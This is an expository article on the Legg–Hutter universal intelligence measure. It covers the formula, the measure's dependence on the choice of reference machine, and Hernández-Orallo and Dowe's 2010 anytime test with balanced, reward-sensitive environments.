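# The Legg–Hutter universal intelligence measure and the attempts to turn it into a test

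## The definition, and what Hutter asked for in 2009

The Legg–Hutter universal intelligence measure is a mathematical definition of intelligence. It assigns a single number, written Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), to any system that can take in information and act on it, such as a person, an animal, a chess program or a language model. In *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) collected psychologists' definitions of human intelligence and looked for what they had in common. This led to their working definition, "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ..." They then expressed the parts of that sentence mathematically.

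Nobody can compute Υ exactly, and Legg and Hutter left a practical test for later. The definition still serves as a theoretical reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-authored, uses it to ground its discussion of human-level AI and superintelligence, but warns against taking it literally.

### Agents, environments and rewards

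An agent is any system that receives observations and rewards and sends back actions. An environment is the program or probability rule that produces those observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions. In each cycle, the environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action, which may depend on everything that has happened so far. Rewards replace instructions, as they do in animal training, because a tester cannot assume that every agent understands language.

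Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a guessing game. In each round, the player guesses how many heads will come up in a toss of two 50-cent coins, and wins both coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is $1 or $0. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds, while guessing none or two wins a quarter. If the coins have a strong bias, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess.

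Because rewards arrive over time, the tester also has to decide how to weigh early rewards against later ones. Suppose one agent quickly learns to earn 0.9 in every cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and earns 1.0 per cycle from then on. The quick agent leads 90 to 36 after 100 cycles but trails 900 to 936 after 1,000. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, usually deal with this by multiplying each reward by a fixed factor for every cycle that passes before it arrives. With a factor of 0.95, the agent in effect plans about 20 cycles ahead, and a different factor may produce a different ranking.

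Legg and Hutter wanted one definition without such an adjustable parameter, so they admit only environments whose total reward over all cycles can never exceed 1. Each environment then has its own time preference built in, and the agent's score in it, V(π,μ), is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ.

### Which environments count, and for how much

Legg and Hutter define the "wide range of environments" as every computable environment that respects this limit. An environment is computable if a program can calculate the probability of each observation and reward. Computable environments can still involve chance. For example, a very short program can give the probabilities for a series of fair coin tosses, even though no program can predict the results. A wider class would include environments without any finite description, which no computer could run as a test.

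The class of environments is still infinite, and equal weights on infinitely many environments cannot add up to 1, so some must count for more than others. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data.

Their argument comes from IQ tests. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone answers 10, because the k-th number is 2k. But the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, and its next value is 58. (It equals 2k plus a term that is zero for the first four numbers.) The answer 10 counts as correct because 2k is the simpler rule, so IQ tests already measure the use of Occam's razor as part of intelligence. An agent in an unknown environment has the same problem in every cycle, since many possible environments fit what it has seen. Preferring the simplest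 helps on average only if the score gives simple environments more weight.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to the razor as a motivation for the measure. The objection has some force, because the IQ example shows that people regard the simpler answer as the clever one, but not that simple environments are more common or that success in them matters more. Some uneven weighting is unavoidable, but it does not have to be this one.

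Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K. The K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on the reference machine, a fixed universal Turing machine. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short loop prints it. A typical random string of the same length has a K of about a trillion, because no program much shorter than the string can produce it. A program can list all the computable environments, and Legg and Hutter define K(μ) as the complexity of the environment μ's position in that list.

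Changing the reference machine changes K by at most the length of a program that translates between the two machines. But the change can alter how agents score relative to one another, as Legg and Hutter (2006) had already conceded in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*.

A harder obstacle for a tester is that no procedure computes K. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and there is no general way to tell whether a running program will ever finish. Levin complexity, Kt, can be computed. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) defines it as the program's length plus the logarithm of its running time, minimised over all programs with the right output. For example, a 20-bit program that takes 1,024 steps has a total of 20 + 10 = 30 bits, while a 25-bit program that produces the same output in 16 steps has a total of 25 + 4 = 29.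 If no other program is shorter or has a lower total, K is 20 and Kt is 29. The search for Kt ends because a tester who has found a program with a total of 30 can abandon any other program once its total exceeds 30.

An environment can be complex without being difficult. Legg and Hutter describe one with complex relations between actions and observations, in which the reward is at its maximum whatever the agent does. Its K is high, yet an agent that does nothing scores as well as any other. In their account, a problem is difficult when its simplest good solution is complex. They nevertheless weight environments by complexity, because Occam's razor applies to an agent's hypotheses about its whole environment and not just the part that brings reward. This is a problem for anyone building a test, because sorting environments by K does not sort them from easy to hard, and some environments cannot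 distinguish a good agent from a bad one.

### The formula and one environment in numbers

Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, which makes the weight 2^−K(μ). Legg and Hutter then multiply the agent's expected reward in each environment by that weight and add up the results:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) · V(π,μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments with total reward of at most 1. No program that the reference machine accepts is the beginning of another, so the weights also sum to at most 1. Υ therefore lies between 0 and 1. The 2006 paper also gives an equivalent definition of Υ as the agent's expected reward in a single environment, the universal mixture, which is the weighted average of all the environments in the sum.

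One of Legg and Hutter's environments is simple enough to work out by hand. The agent has two actions, up and down, and observes nothing. In cycle k it receives a reward of 2^−k if its last two actions differed, and 0 if they were the same. The first reward can come only in the third cycle, after the agent has acted twice. An agent that always alternates receives 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + … = 1/4 in total. A random agent changes its action half the time, so its expected total is 1/8, and an agent that never changes its action receives 0.

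Suppose that this environment had a K of 10. Its weight would be 2^−10, or 1/1,024.

| Agent | Expected reward V | Contribution to Υ |
|---|---|---|
| Strict alternator | 1/4 | 1/4,096 (about 0.00024) |
| Random agent | 1/8 | 1/8,192 (about 0.00012) |
| Agent that never changes its action | 0 | 0 |

These amounts are tiny, but an environment with a K of 20 matters far less. Even a perfect score of 1 there would add less than a millionth to Υ, under a hundredth of what the random agent earns here.

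*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) treats this as a defect, because almost all environments have a K above 100, yet an agent's Υ depends almost completely on those with a K of 100 or below. The same feature helps in practical testing. Legg and Hutter suggested approximating the sum by working through environments from the shortest program upwards, provided that the tester resets the agent each time so that it cannot learn the order of the list.

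The example also shows how strongly the limit on total reward can favour quick learners. An agent that chooses "up" ten times and begins to alternate with its eleventh action earns only 1/2,048, even though it acts perfectly from then on, because nearly all the reward has gone by that point.

### From a random agent to AIXI

Legg and Hutter did not calculate Υ for any agent. They argued instead that it puts a few simple agents in a sensible order.

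An agent that acts at random has a low Υ because it exploits no regularities, even simple ones. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores very low. It plays chess extremely well, but the rules of chess take a fairly long program to specify, so that environment has little weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter don't say which of the two scores higher.

They rank a simple learner above both. It keeps a table of the rewards that followed each pair of observation and action, and 90% of the time it picks the action with the best record. Otherwise it acts at random. It cannot master the alternating environment, where the right action depends on the previous one. A version whose table covers the last two cycles can, so it ranks higher. A version that looks two rewards ahead ranks higher still. Legg and Hutter illustrate its advantage with a playground slide. Resting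 at the bottom gives a small reward in every cycle. Climbing gives no reward at first, but sliding down then gives more than five times the reward of two cycles of rest. Agents that look only at the next reward stay at the bottom, except when they climb at random.

Legg and Hutter sketched these comparisons without proving them. A longer table takes longer to fill, so the learner with the longer memory could well earn less where the short table already captures everything useful. They qualified this comparison with "in general" and admitted that it is usually hard to establish which of two more complex agents has the higher Υ. They were also unsure where people would rank. They thought a person might not score very high next to some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

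AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier, has the highest possible Υ. Before each action, AIXI considers every program that could have produced its history so far and weights each by 2 to the power of minus the program's length. It works out what might follow from each course of action under each program, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI. Its maximum score is not independent evidence for AIXI or Υ, because Υ derives from a ranking that Hutter built to reflect AIXI's equations.

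### The open problems

Two years later, in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) listed the problems that remained. He calls the measure the Intelligence Order Relation, a name from his work on AIXI, but the original relation is more demanding than Υ. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's exposition of AIXI, one agent ranks at or above another only if its expected reward is at least as high in every cycle and after every possible history. Two agents with different strengths may therefore have no ranking between them, whereas Υ gives each a number.

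Section 7 of the 2009 paper contains three problems about defining intelligence.

In Problem 7a, Hutter asked how the relation compares in theory with conventional IQ tests and with the performance tests that AI researchers use, which he thought was only partly understood. He also asked whether the relation might be too general. He proposed narrowing it to particular classes of problem and comparing each narrowed version with the standard measure for that class.

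In Problem 7b, Hutter asks for a practical version that accounts for limited computing resources. His example to follow was the C-test of 1998, a test of letter series that uses Kt in place of K. He warned that there are many kinds of resource-bounded complexity, and that someone would have to examine the advantages and disadvantages of each. Another candidate was Jürgen Schmidhuber's Speed Prior, a weighting that also counts running time against a program.

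Problem 7c is to program the test and try it out, once a computable version exists. Hutter suggested giving the test to people and looking for a correlation with their IQ scores. A more modest experiment would be limited to classification or sequence prediction, and would check whether the test ranks algorithms in the same order as standard measures and real-world performance do.

A fourth problem, 4h, is to find a way to identify "natural" universal Turing machines. It appears in an earlier section of the paper but bears directly on any test. Results in algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of program length on which K rests, hold only up to constants that depend on the machine, and Hutter wanted to determine those constants. One approach would be to list several desirable properties and show that some machine has them all. A more ambitious one would be to find the single best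 machine. Hutter thought a proper solution would remove one of the two most important criticisms of the field.

Hutter roughly ranked all 28 problems in the paper by importance or interest, time required, and difficulty. A problem about agents that have to model one another ranked first for importance. The four problems that matter for a test ranked as follows.

| Problem | Importance | Time needed | Difficulty |
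|---|---|---|---|
| 4h: natural universal machines | 2nd | 2nd | 1st |
| 7b: a practical, resource-bounded version | 3rd | 13th | 9th |
| 7c: experiments | 5th | 5th | 25th |
| 7a: comparison with other measures | 25th | 26th | 19th |

Hutter thought the experiments would be slow but fairly easy, given a computable version to run. He considered the choice of machine the hardest item on the list.

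## Choosing the reference machine and the weights

Anyone who wants to turn Υ into a test has to pick a reference machine, because the environments' weights depend on it. Legg and Hutter did not expect this choice to matter much. They relied on the invariance theorem, the standard result that switching machines changes K by at most c bits, where c is the length of a translation program and is the same for every object.

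The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of machine can affect prediction. An ideal predictor that gives each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length, and repeatedly guesses the next bit of a computable sequence, makes at most a constant multiple of the sequence's K wrong guesses (Leike and Hutter, 2015, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*). Changing the machine can therefore add only a fixed number to this limit, which hardly matters over a million bits.

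Υ has no such protection, because K is an exponent in its formula. Adding c bits to an environment's K divides its weight by 2^c, so 20 extra bits divide it by about a million. If one environment's K rises by 20 bits and another's falls by 20, the ratio between their weights changes by a factor of about a trillion. A longer test does not help, because the weights stay the same however long the agent plays.

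Changing the lengths of programs by one bit can reverse the ranking of two agents. The alternating environment described earlier gives a reward of 2^−k in cycle k if the agent's last two actions differed. A mirror-image environment gives the same reward if they were the same. An agent that always alternates gets a total reward of 1/4 in the alternating environment and nothing in the mirror image, while for an agent that never changes its action the totals are reversed. Suppose that machine U has a one-bit program for the alternating environment and a two-bit program for the mirror image, which gives them weights of 1/2 and 1/4, and that on machine V the lengths are swapped. If the two agents get the same rewards in every other environment, the alternating agent ranks higher on U and the unchanging agent ranks higher on V.

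| Agent | Contribution to Υ on machine U | Contribution to Υ on machine V |
|---|---|---|
| Strict alternator | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Agent that never changes its action | 1/16 | 1/8 |

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, warn of exactly this: two machines may give their largest weights to quite different environments.

### Hibbard's rigged machine and the case against equal weights

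*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2009) shows that one environment of the tester's choice can decide almost the whole score. On Hibbard's machine, the one-bit program "1" produces the chosen environment. Programs that start with 1 to n zeros followed by a 1 never halt. Any other program must be an ordinary program with n + 1 zeros in front. The machine is still universal, since it can run every ordinary program this way, but the chosen environment has a weight of 1/2 and all the others together have less than 2^−n. With n = 10, an agent's score is half its reward in the chosen environment, plus less than 1/1,024.

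Hibbard (2008) applied this to AIXI in an extended version of the paper. Given a table of what AIXI would do in its first n steps, one can build an environment that gives AIXI no reward for those steps but gives some other agent the full reward. If that environment gets half the weight, the other agent can outscore AIXI. This does not contradict the proof that AIXI gets the maximum score, because that proof assumes the agent and the measure use the same reference machine.

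Equal weights would prevent rigging, but they would also make the measure useless. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that all optimisation algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all finite environments. Hibbard proved a version for agents in environments that have a finite number of internal states and never return to a state they have left. If all such environments with the same number of states count equally, every agent's score is the average of the possible rewards. For example, when the rewards are 0 and 1, a brilliant agent and a random one both score 1/2.

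The proof pairs each environment that gives a reward of 1 for a certain action in a certain state with another that gives 0 there but is otherwise identical. The agent cannot tell them apart until it receives the reward, and it cannot use that knowledge afterwards because the state will not recur. Hibbard concluded that a useful measure must favour environments whose past helps an agent predict their future. Short programs tend to produce such environments, so he kept program length as the basis for the weights.

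His remedy was to leave out environments below a minimum size. If there is also a maximum size, the number of environments is finite, so the weights no longer have to shrink as environments grow, and larger environments can even have more weight. He also wanted testers to write the environments in an ordinary programming language.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe agreed that a minimum makes the score less dependent on the machine, but they saw no clear way to choose its value. Leaving out simple environments also makes weak agents hard to measure, and large environments usually need more interaction before the score is reliable. A minimum does not prevent deliberate rigging either if the weights still depend on program length, because a machine could give the chosen environment a program of exactly the minimum length and give all the others much longer ones. The ordinary programming language is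 the better safeguard, because its designers had no particular agent in mind.

### How Leike and Hutter made AIXI follow any policy

Leike and Hutter, who took the argument much further, treat Υ as an agent's expected reward in the universal mixture, with later rewards discounted so that the total lies between 0 and 1. Their proof starts from the fact that adding a computable environment to a universal mixture, in almost any proportion, produces another universal mixture. The definition requires only that every computable environment have a positive weight, which remains true even if the new environment gets 99.9% of the weight and the old mixture 0.1%.

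Leike and Hutter next pick a policy, a rule for choosing actions. Any computable policy will do, including "do nothing". They then construct an environment that behaves exactly like the old mixture for as long as the agent follows the policy, and gives zero reward forever after the first departure. They give this environment a weight of 1/2 and the old mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small positive number. They call the result a dogmatic prior.

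With ε = 0.1, the weights are 0.5 and 0.05. While AIXI follows the policy, both parts of the new mixture predict the same observations and rewards, so no evidence can change the ratio of their weights. AIXI continues to give the punishing environment a probability of about 0.909 (1/1.1) and the old mixture about 0.091 (0.1/1.1).

If AIXI now departed from the policy, it would get nothing with probability 0.909 and at most 1 with probability 0.091, so departing is worth at most 0.091. Following the policy is worth whatever the policy would earn in the old mixture. If that is more than 0.1, AIXI follows the policy and never learns whether the punishment is real, because it could only find out by departing.

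A dogmatic prior can make AIXI do worse than random guessing. In a task that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit, it can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which earns an average of 1/3, while random guessing would earn 1/2. The threat fails only if AIXI maximises the next reward alone, because a later punishment then has no effect on its choice.

Because of discounting, rewards after a certain step hardly count, and a small enough ε keeps AIXI on the chosen policy until then. AIXI has the highest possible Υ on that machine, and the policy scores almost the same because it takes the same actions up to that step. Therefore, for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is a machine on which its Υ is as close to the maximum as one likes.

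AIXI can also score close to the minimum. One way to cause this is to keep the measure fixed and build AIXI on a different reference machine, with a dogmatic prior that holds it to one of the worst policies. Another is to keep AIXI fixed and change the measure so that 99.9% of the weight goes to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward for ever, while any other first action leads to full reward for ever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and an agent that starts with any other action scores at least 0.999.

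A reference machine can also give all agents the same score if the test has a fixed length. Suppose that an agent has two actions and the test lasts m steps. The machine reads the first m bits of each program as a list of steps at which to swap the agent's action for the other one. All such lists have equal weight, so every sequence of actions does equally well. Hibbard had wanted a machine like this, and noted that one would be possible if the measure added up programs instead of distinct environments, as Leike and Hutter's version does.

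These theorems prove that universality alone does not make a machine fair, so a value of Υ is meaningless until the tester names the machine. They do not establish how often two unrigged machines would give conflicting results for real agents. In his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) calls Legg–Hutter intelligence "entirely subjective". That is reasonable while the choice of machine is open. Once a tester has fixed and published a machine, each agent has a definite score, and the dispute is about whether the machine was a sensible choice.

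### The search for a natural machine

Legg and Hutter replied that the constant in the invariance theorem is small for reasonable machines. They also discussed limiting the complexity of the reference machine. Hutter was more guarded in 2009. He put "only" in quotation marks when he wrote that a new machine changes K only by a constant, and he referred readers to the open problem of natural machines.

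A constant that is negligible for prediction can greatly change the weights in Υ. Suppose that two simple machines can each simulate the other with a 200-bit program. Those 25 bytes matter little to a predictor with a few kilobytes of data, but switching machines could change an environment's weight in Υ by a factor of up to 2^200, or about 10^60. The invariance theorem gives only an upper limit, so the real differences may be far smaller, but a tester would have to measure them.

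A simple reference machine leaves less room to hide a favourite environment, which is partly why AIQ, the sampled version of Υ, uses a very small programming language. Simplicity doesn't fully prevent rigging, though. In Leike and Hutter's construction, describing the rigged machine takes roughly as many bits as describing the ordinary machine, the policy and ε together, and a policy such as "do nothing" adds very few bits.

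In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Müller looked for a mathematical way to tell natural machines from unnatural ones. He began with a string of a million random bits. An ordinary machine that runs random programs will produce this string with a probability of about 2^−1,000,000. He then altered the machine so that the program "0" prints the string, while a "1" in front of any other program runs it as before. The probability is now over 1/2. The altered machine can imitate the ordinary one by adding one bit to each program, but the ordinary machine needs the entire million-bit string to imitate the altered one. Müller therefore proposed that unnatural machines are those that are hard for other machines to imitate.

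To make this precise, Müller used a random walk. A machine that has read part of its input then behaves like a different machine, so random input bits lead from one universal machine to another. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent at each machine would measure how natural that machine is. He proved that it does not settle by constructing an infinite series of machines in which each leads to the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1, so the walk can follow the series and never return.

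Müller also had a more general reason to doubt that the dependence on the machine can be removed. If we exchange every machine's outputs according to one fixed rule, as if renaming the objects that the outputs describe, the renamed machines imitate one another exactly as the originals did. Nothing in these relations favours the originals, and Müller argued that any other attempt to remove the dependence would meet the same ambiguity. The walk does settle for some restricted sets of machines, but the renamed version of such a set is an equally good candidate. His later *Law without law* (2017) fixes an arbitrary universal machine.

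Leike and Hutter also considered requiring that the chosen machine and some trusted machine be able to simulate each other with short programs. They recognised that this moves the problem to the choice of the trusted machine. The requirement is also easier to meet than it seems, since their rigged machine with ε = 0.1 needs at most 4 extra bits to simulate the ordinary one.

The remaining option is to model the reference machine on the real world. Hibbard argued that people predict events by noticing that a situation resembles earlier ones, and that numbers can resemble each other in more ways than unstructured symbols can. He therefore proposed a numerical programming language, with numbers for actions and observations. In short programs written in such a language, a small change in an action usually produces a small change in the result, as it often does in the physical world. The test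 then measures success in worlds like ours rather than in computable worlds generally, a trade-off that is worthwhile for most testers. In 2026 researchers also began to use language models as reference machines, which likewise brings in assumptions about the real world.

It makes sense for a tester to repeat the scoring on several independently designed reference machines. If the ranking stays the same, the choice of machine probably did not produce it.

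### How much simple environments count

Even with a perfectly natural reference machine, we would still have to decide whether the weight should halve with every extra bit of complexity. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe roughly estimate that environments with a complexity of 4 or less carry about 95% of the score. For example, on an imaginary machine with one environment of each complexity from 1 upwards, the first four have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, which add up to almost 94% of the total. On a real machine, even the shortest environment may need a much longer program, so the cut-off will be different. But Hibbard pointed out that on every machine, a finite number of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of the score.

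A tester who draws environments at random according to these weights will draw the simplest ones again and again. If the tester rules out repeats, the sample becomes little more than a list in order of complexity. The weights also affect how agents rank. Suppose that one agent gets full reward in every environment of up to 20 bits and none in more complex ones, while another earns 0.9 in every environment. On the imaginary machine, the first scores over 0.999999 and the second 0.9. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe doubted that the first is more intelligent. Hibbard added that a few lucky early actions in simple environments can give a weaker agent a lead that a better agent cannot make up in difficult ones.

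The concentration of weight also rewards memorisation. Leike and Hutter noted that an agent can score well by storing a table of what AIXI would do in its first steps. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* proves that in any single deterministic environment, some agent that ignores all its observations and rewards earns exactly as much as the best learner. A tester therefore needs many environments with substantial weight and should keep them secret from the agents' designers.

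Letting the weights fall more slowly spreads them over more environments. If the weights on the imaginary machine were 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on, they would still add up to 1, but the first four environments would carry 80%, and it would take 19 to reach 95%. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe mention such slow series, as well as weights that stay equal up to a threshold and then decline slowly. Their anytime test instead adapts the complexity of the environments to the agent.

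*Intelligence via ultrafilters* raises the same objection about simple environments. It replaces the weighted sum with an election that counts each environment as one vote for the agent that gets more reward in it, regardless of the margin. An ultrafilter, a concept from mathematical logic, determines which sets of environments form a winning majority. With a suitable ultrafilter, no finite group of environments can decide the result. But logicians have proved that nobody can write down an explicit example of such an ultrafilter, so the method cannot serve as a test.

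### Whether simplicity should count at all

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* rejects the appeal to Occam's razor altogether. It argues that "simplicity" is vague, that people mean very different things by it, and that there is no serious basis for believing simpler environments are more likely to be real. Nature contains both simple and complex things, from particles to galaxies. The paper argues for decision theory instead, which starts with a set of possible states of the world and rules out any option that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

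Leike and Hutter proved that no policy is dominated across all computable environments, so discarding dominated policies would not narrow the field. Whenever two policies choose different actions after the same history, some environment gives full reward from then on to an agent following one and no reward to an agent following the other. To rank agents, a tester therefore needs either to weight the environments or to use a narrower class of them.

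The razor also has direct defences. Tom Sterkenburg (2025), whom the decision-theoretic paper itself quotes, argues from statistical learning theory that a preference for simple hypotheses helps a learner to generalise beyond its data, without assuming that the truth is simple. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam’s Razor in Supervised Learning*, respond to the claim that successful algorithms always need knowledge of their particular field. They argue that a general bias towards simplicity is enough for every problem whose data have some structure.

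Both defences of the razor concern which hypotheses a learner should prefer. Hibbard observed that programs in Υ are questions rather than answers, and that longer programs are harder questions, so one could argue that they deserve more weight. He conceded that weights cannot keep increasing with length, because infinitely many weights with a finite sum must eventually approach zero. But this does not determine how fast they fall, and neither defence gives a reason to halve the weight with each additional bit.

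## Choosing environments, rewards and time limits: the anytime test of 2010

Even after choosing a reference machine, a tester cannot run Υ as a test, because the definition covers infinitely many environments, lets each run forever, and weights them by an uncomputable quantity. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe addressed these obstacles with an anytime test, which a tester can stop at any moment and which should give a better estimate the longer it runs. They intended it to work for people, animals and programs without prior knowledge of their ability or speed.

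Drawing a finite sample of environments, cutting each one off after a while and replacing K with a computable variant is not enough to produce a usable test. Every agent would get the same score in many of the sampled environments, and the scores from the others would not be comparable.

### Environments without dead ends

Some very short programs make useless test items. One, which has a high weight on many reference machines, repeats the same observation and reward forever. Another gives a reward of 1 after the first action and 0 after that. This stays within Legg and Hutter's limit on total reward, but every agent gets the same result.

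Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore admit only reward-sensitive environments, in which the agent's actions can always change its future reward. More precisely, for a fixed number n, any history of actions must have two possible continuations of the same length, at most n actions, that bring different total rewards.

An agent can still make a permanent mistake, such as going through the wrong door and never getting back, as long as its actions continue to affect its rewards on the other side. Some reinforcement learning researchers make the stronger assumption that an agent can always recover from a bad decision. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe rejected this assumption because many real environments contain mistakes that can't be undone, and agents that can always recover tend to become hasty.

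Draughts fails the condition because a player can reach a position in which every move loses. A tester can fix this by scoring a loss after 45 moves higher than a loss after 25. The value of n matters too, because a large n would allow an environment that gives no reward for thousands of actions.

### A complexity measure that counts slow responses

Levin complexity, Kt, works for a string because the program eventually finishes printing it. An environment never finishes, so its total running time has no limit. A short program may also need hours for a single response, which would make the test impractical. The 2010 paper therefore defines a variant, Ktmax, which counts only the slowest response:

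Ktmax(μ,n) = the minimum, over all programs for μ, of program length + log₂(slowest response time in the first n interactions)

For example, a 20-bit program whose slowest response takes about a trillion steps has a total of 60 bits. If its slowest response took 1,024 steps, the total would be 30 bits, and the program would be about a billion times more likely to appear in the test.

The limit of n interactions keeps the measure computable, because there is always a slowest response among the first n. Without the limit, Ktmax could be infinite. For example, if an environment's i-th response depends on whether i is a prime number, larger values of i take longer to check, so an infinite run has no slowest response.

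The calculation can still be enormous, because finding the slowest response means checking every possible sequence of actions. With three actions and 20 interactions, there are 3^20 sequences, or about 3.5 billion. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expected this to take far more computing than the C-test's letter series had, but a tester can do the work in advance and store a pool of environments.

### Average rewards and balanced environments

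The anytime test removes the limit on total reward and uses the average reward per interaction. If the total could never exceed 1, the average over a finite test of 1,000 interactions would be at most 0.001, and every agent's average would approach zero as the test got longer. Adding up the rewards without a limit wouldn't work either, because Legg and Hutter's rewards are never negative, so even a random agent's total would grow for as long as it played.

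Average rewards from different environments may still not be comparable. If a random agent averages 0.7 in one environment and 0.1 in another, an average of 0.5 is poor in the first and good in the second. The test therefore uses only balanced environments, with rewards between −1 and 1 and an expected reward of zero for a random agent. Negative rewards can be given without hurting the subject. An ape could get no fruit when the reward is below −1/3, one piece when it is around zero and two pieces when it is above 1/3.

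In one of the paper's examples, a robot can press one of three buttons, each belonging to a cell. In every round, a white ball and a black ball lie in two different cells. The robot earns 1 for pressing the button of the cell with the white ball, −1 for the black ball and 0 for the empty cell. Only four arrangements occur, all equally likely.

| Cells 1, 2 and 3 | Button 1 | Button 2 | Button 3 |
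|---|---|---|---|
| empty, white, black | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| empty, black, white | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| white, empty, black | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| white, black, empty | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | −1/4 | −1/4 |

A robot that presses buttons at random earns the average of the three columns, which is zero, so the environment is balanced. A robot that always follows the white ball earns 1 in every round.

Few existing games are balanced. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest letting random agents play a game many times and shifting the scores so that these agents average zero. Building balance into a whole class of environments is simpler. In one of their classes, the agent moves around a grid with two objects called Good and Evil. Being near Good raises the reward by as much as being equally near Evil lowers it, so an agent that moves at random has an expected reward of zero.

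### Symmetric rewards inside the definition

A robot that always presses button 1 earns 1/2 without looking at the balls or at its rewards. Balance does not protect against this kind of luck, because it concerns only random agents. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, found a theoretical counterpart to balance that does protect against it. They allow rewards between −1 and 1 in Υ itself, but still require the total to lie between −1 and 1.

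They pair each environment with a reversed version, in which rewards become equally large punishments and vice versa. An agent that ignores its rewards behaves identically in both, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. In the reversed three-button environment, for example, always pressing button 1 earns −1/2.

The two results cancel only if both versions of the environment have the same weight. To ensure this, Alexander and Hutter start every program with a bit that determines whether the rewards keep their sign, a method AIQ had already used. Each environment and its reversal then have shortest programs of the same length. Alexander and Hutter proved that on such a machine any agent that ignores its rewards has a Υ of exactly 0. An agent altered to treat rewards as punishments gets the original agent's score with the opposite sign.

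Balance makes a random agent's expected reward zero in every environment. Symmetry guarantees zero only for the weighted sum over all environments, but it does so for every agent that ignores its rewards. A tester can get both properties by using balanced environments and running each one twice, the second time with the sign of every reward reversed. Symmetry does not prevent rigging, because the choice of reference machine can still put almost all the weight on one environment and its reversal. Alexander and Hutter use such a machine in one of their arguments.

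Alexander and Hutter's version also gives some agents negative intelligence. They compare such an agent to a person who answers every question in a true-false test wrongly, which is as hard as answering every question correctly. Without the minus sign, the score measures how consistently an agent can push its rewards to either extreme. Alexander and Hutter consider the score valid with or without the sign, but a test of performance has to keep it.

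### Physical time and the lucky start

Without a time limit, a program that searches through every possibility can match one that finds the answer at once. The anytime test therefore gives the agent a fixed amount of physical time, τ, in each environment. Because the score is an average, a fast but unintelligent agent gains nothing by acting more often.

But an agent can gain by stopping. Suppose that each random action earns 1 or −1 with equal probability. Half the time the first reward is 1, and the agent can stop with an average of 1. Otherwise it keeps acting quickly and at random until its average is positive, then stops. An agent fast enough to always reach that point would average about 0.57 in this balanced environment without learning anything.

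Hernández-Orallo and Dowe respond by counting fewer rewards the earlier the agent stops. If the agent completes N interactions in a slot of length τ and takes its last action at time t, only the first N × t/τ rewards count, rounded down. An agent that acts 20 times in the first 2 seconds of a 10-second slot gets the average of its first four rewards, and one that stops after a single lucky action gets nothing.

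This works as long as the agent cannot predict when the slot will end. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's slides describe the testing period as unknown beforehand. An agent that does know the end time can choose how many of its rewards count. Suppose it takes nine quick random actions in a 10-second slot, and the first five go well but the next four go badly. If it takes a tenth action after exactly 5 seconds and then stops, only the first five rewards count. In the anytime test, each slot is exactly 1.5 times as long as the previous one, so a clever agent could work out when the next one will end. Varying the lengths slightly at random would make this harder.

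### The anytime algorithm

The tester still has to choose how complex the environments are and how long each lasts. Able agents need complex environments and enough time to understand them, while weak agents need simple ones. But if the tester chose different settings for each agent, the scores would not be comparable. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe considered correcting the scores for complexity and length, but expected that people would never agree on how to do it. Their algorithm instead adapts to every agent by the same rule. It uses a complexity level, ξ (xi), measured by Ktmax.

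1. Set ξ to 1 and τ to 1 microsecond.
2. Choose a balanced, reward-sensitive environment with a complexity between ξ − 1 and ξ that the agent has not yet met. If none is left, add 1 to ξ and look again.
3. Let the agent act in it until the time slot ends, and record its average reward.
4. Change ξ to ξ + ξ × reward/2, and τ to 1.5 × τ.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the time runs out or the tester stops the test. The score is the mean of the recorded rewards.

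At level 10, for example, a reward of 0.4 raises ξ to 12 and a reward of −0.4 lowers it to 8. The time slot grows whatever the agent does. A second version replaces physical time with a number of interactions. An agent that does badly in the timed version and well in the second is slow but intelligent. The anYnt project's *Anytime Universal Intelligence* page links to errata for the paper, which are worth checking before implementing the algorithm.

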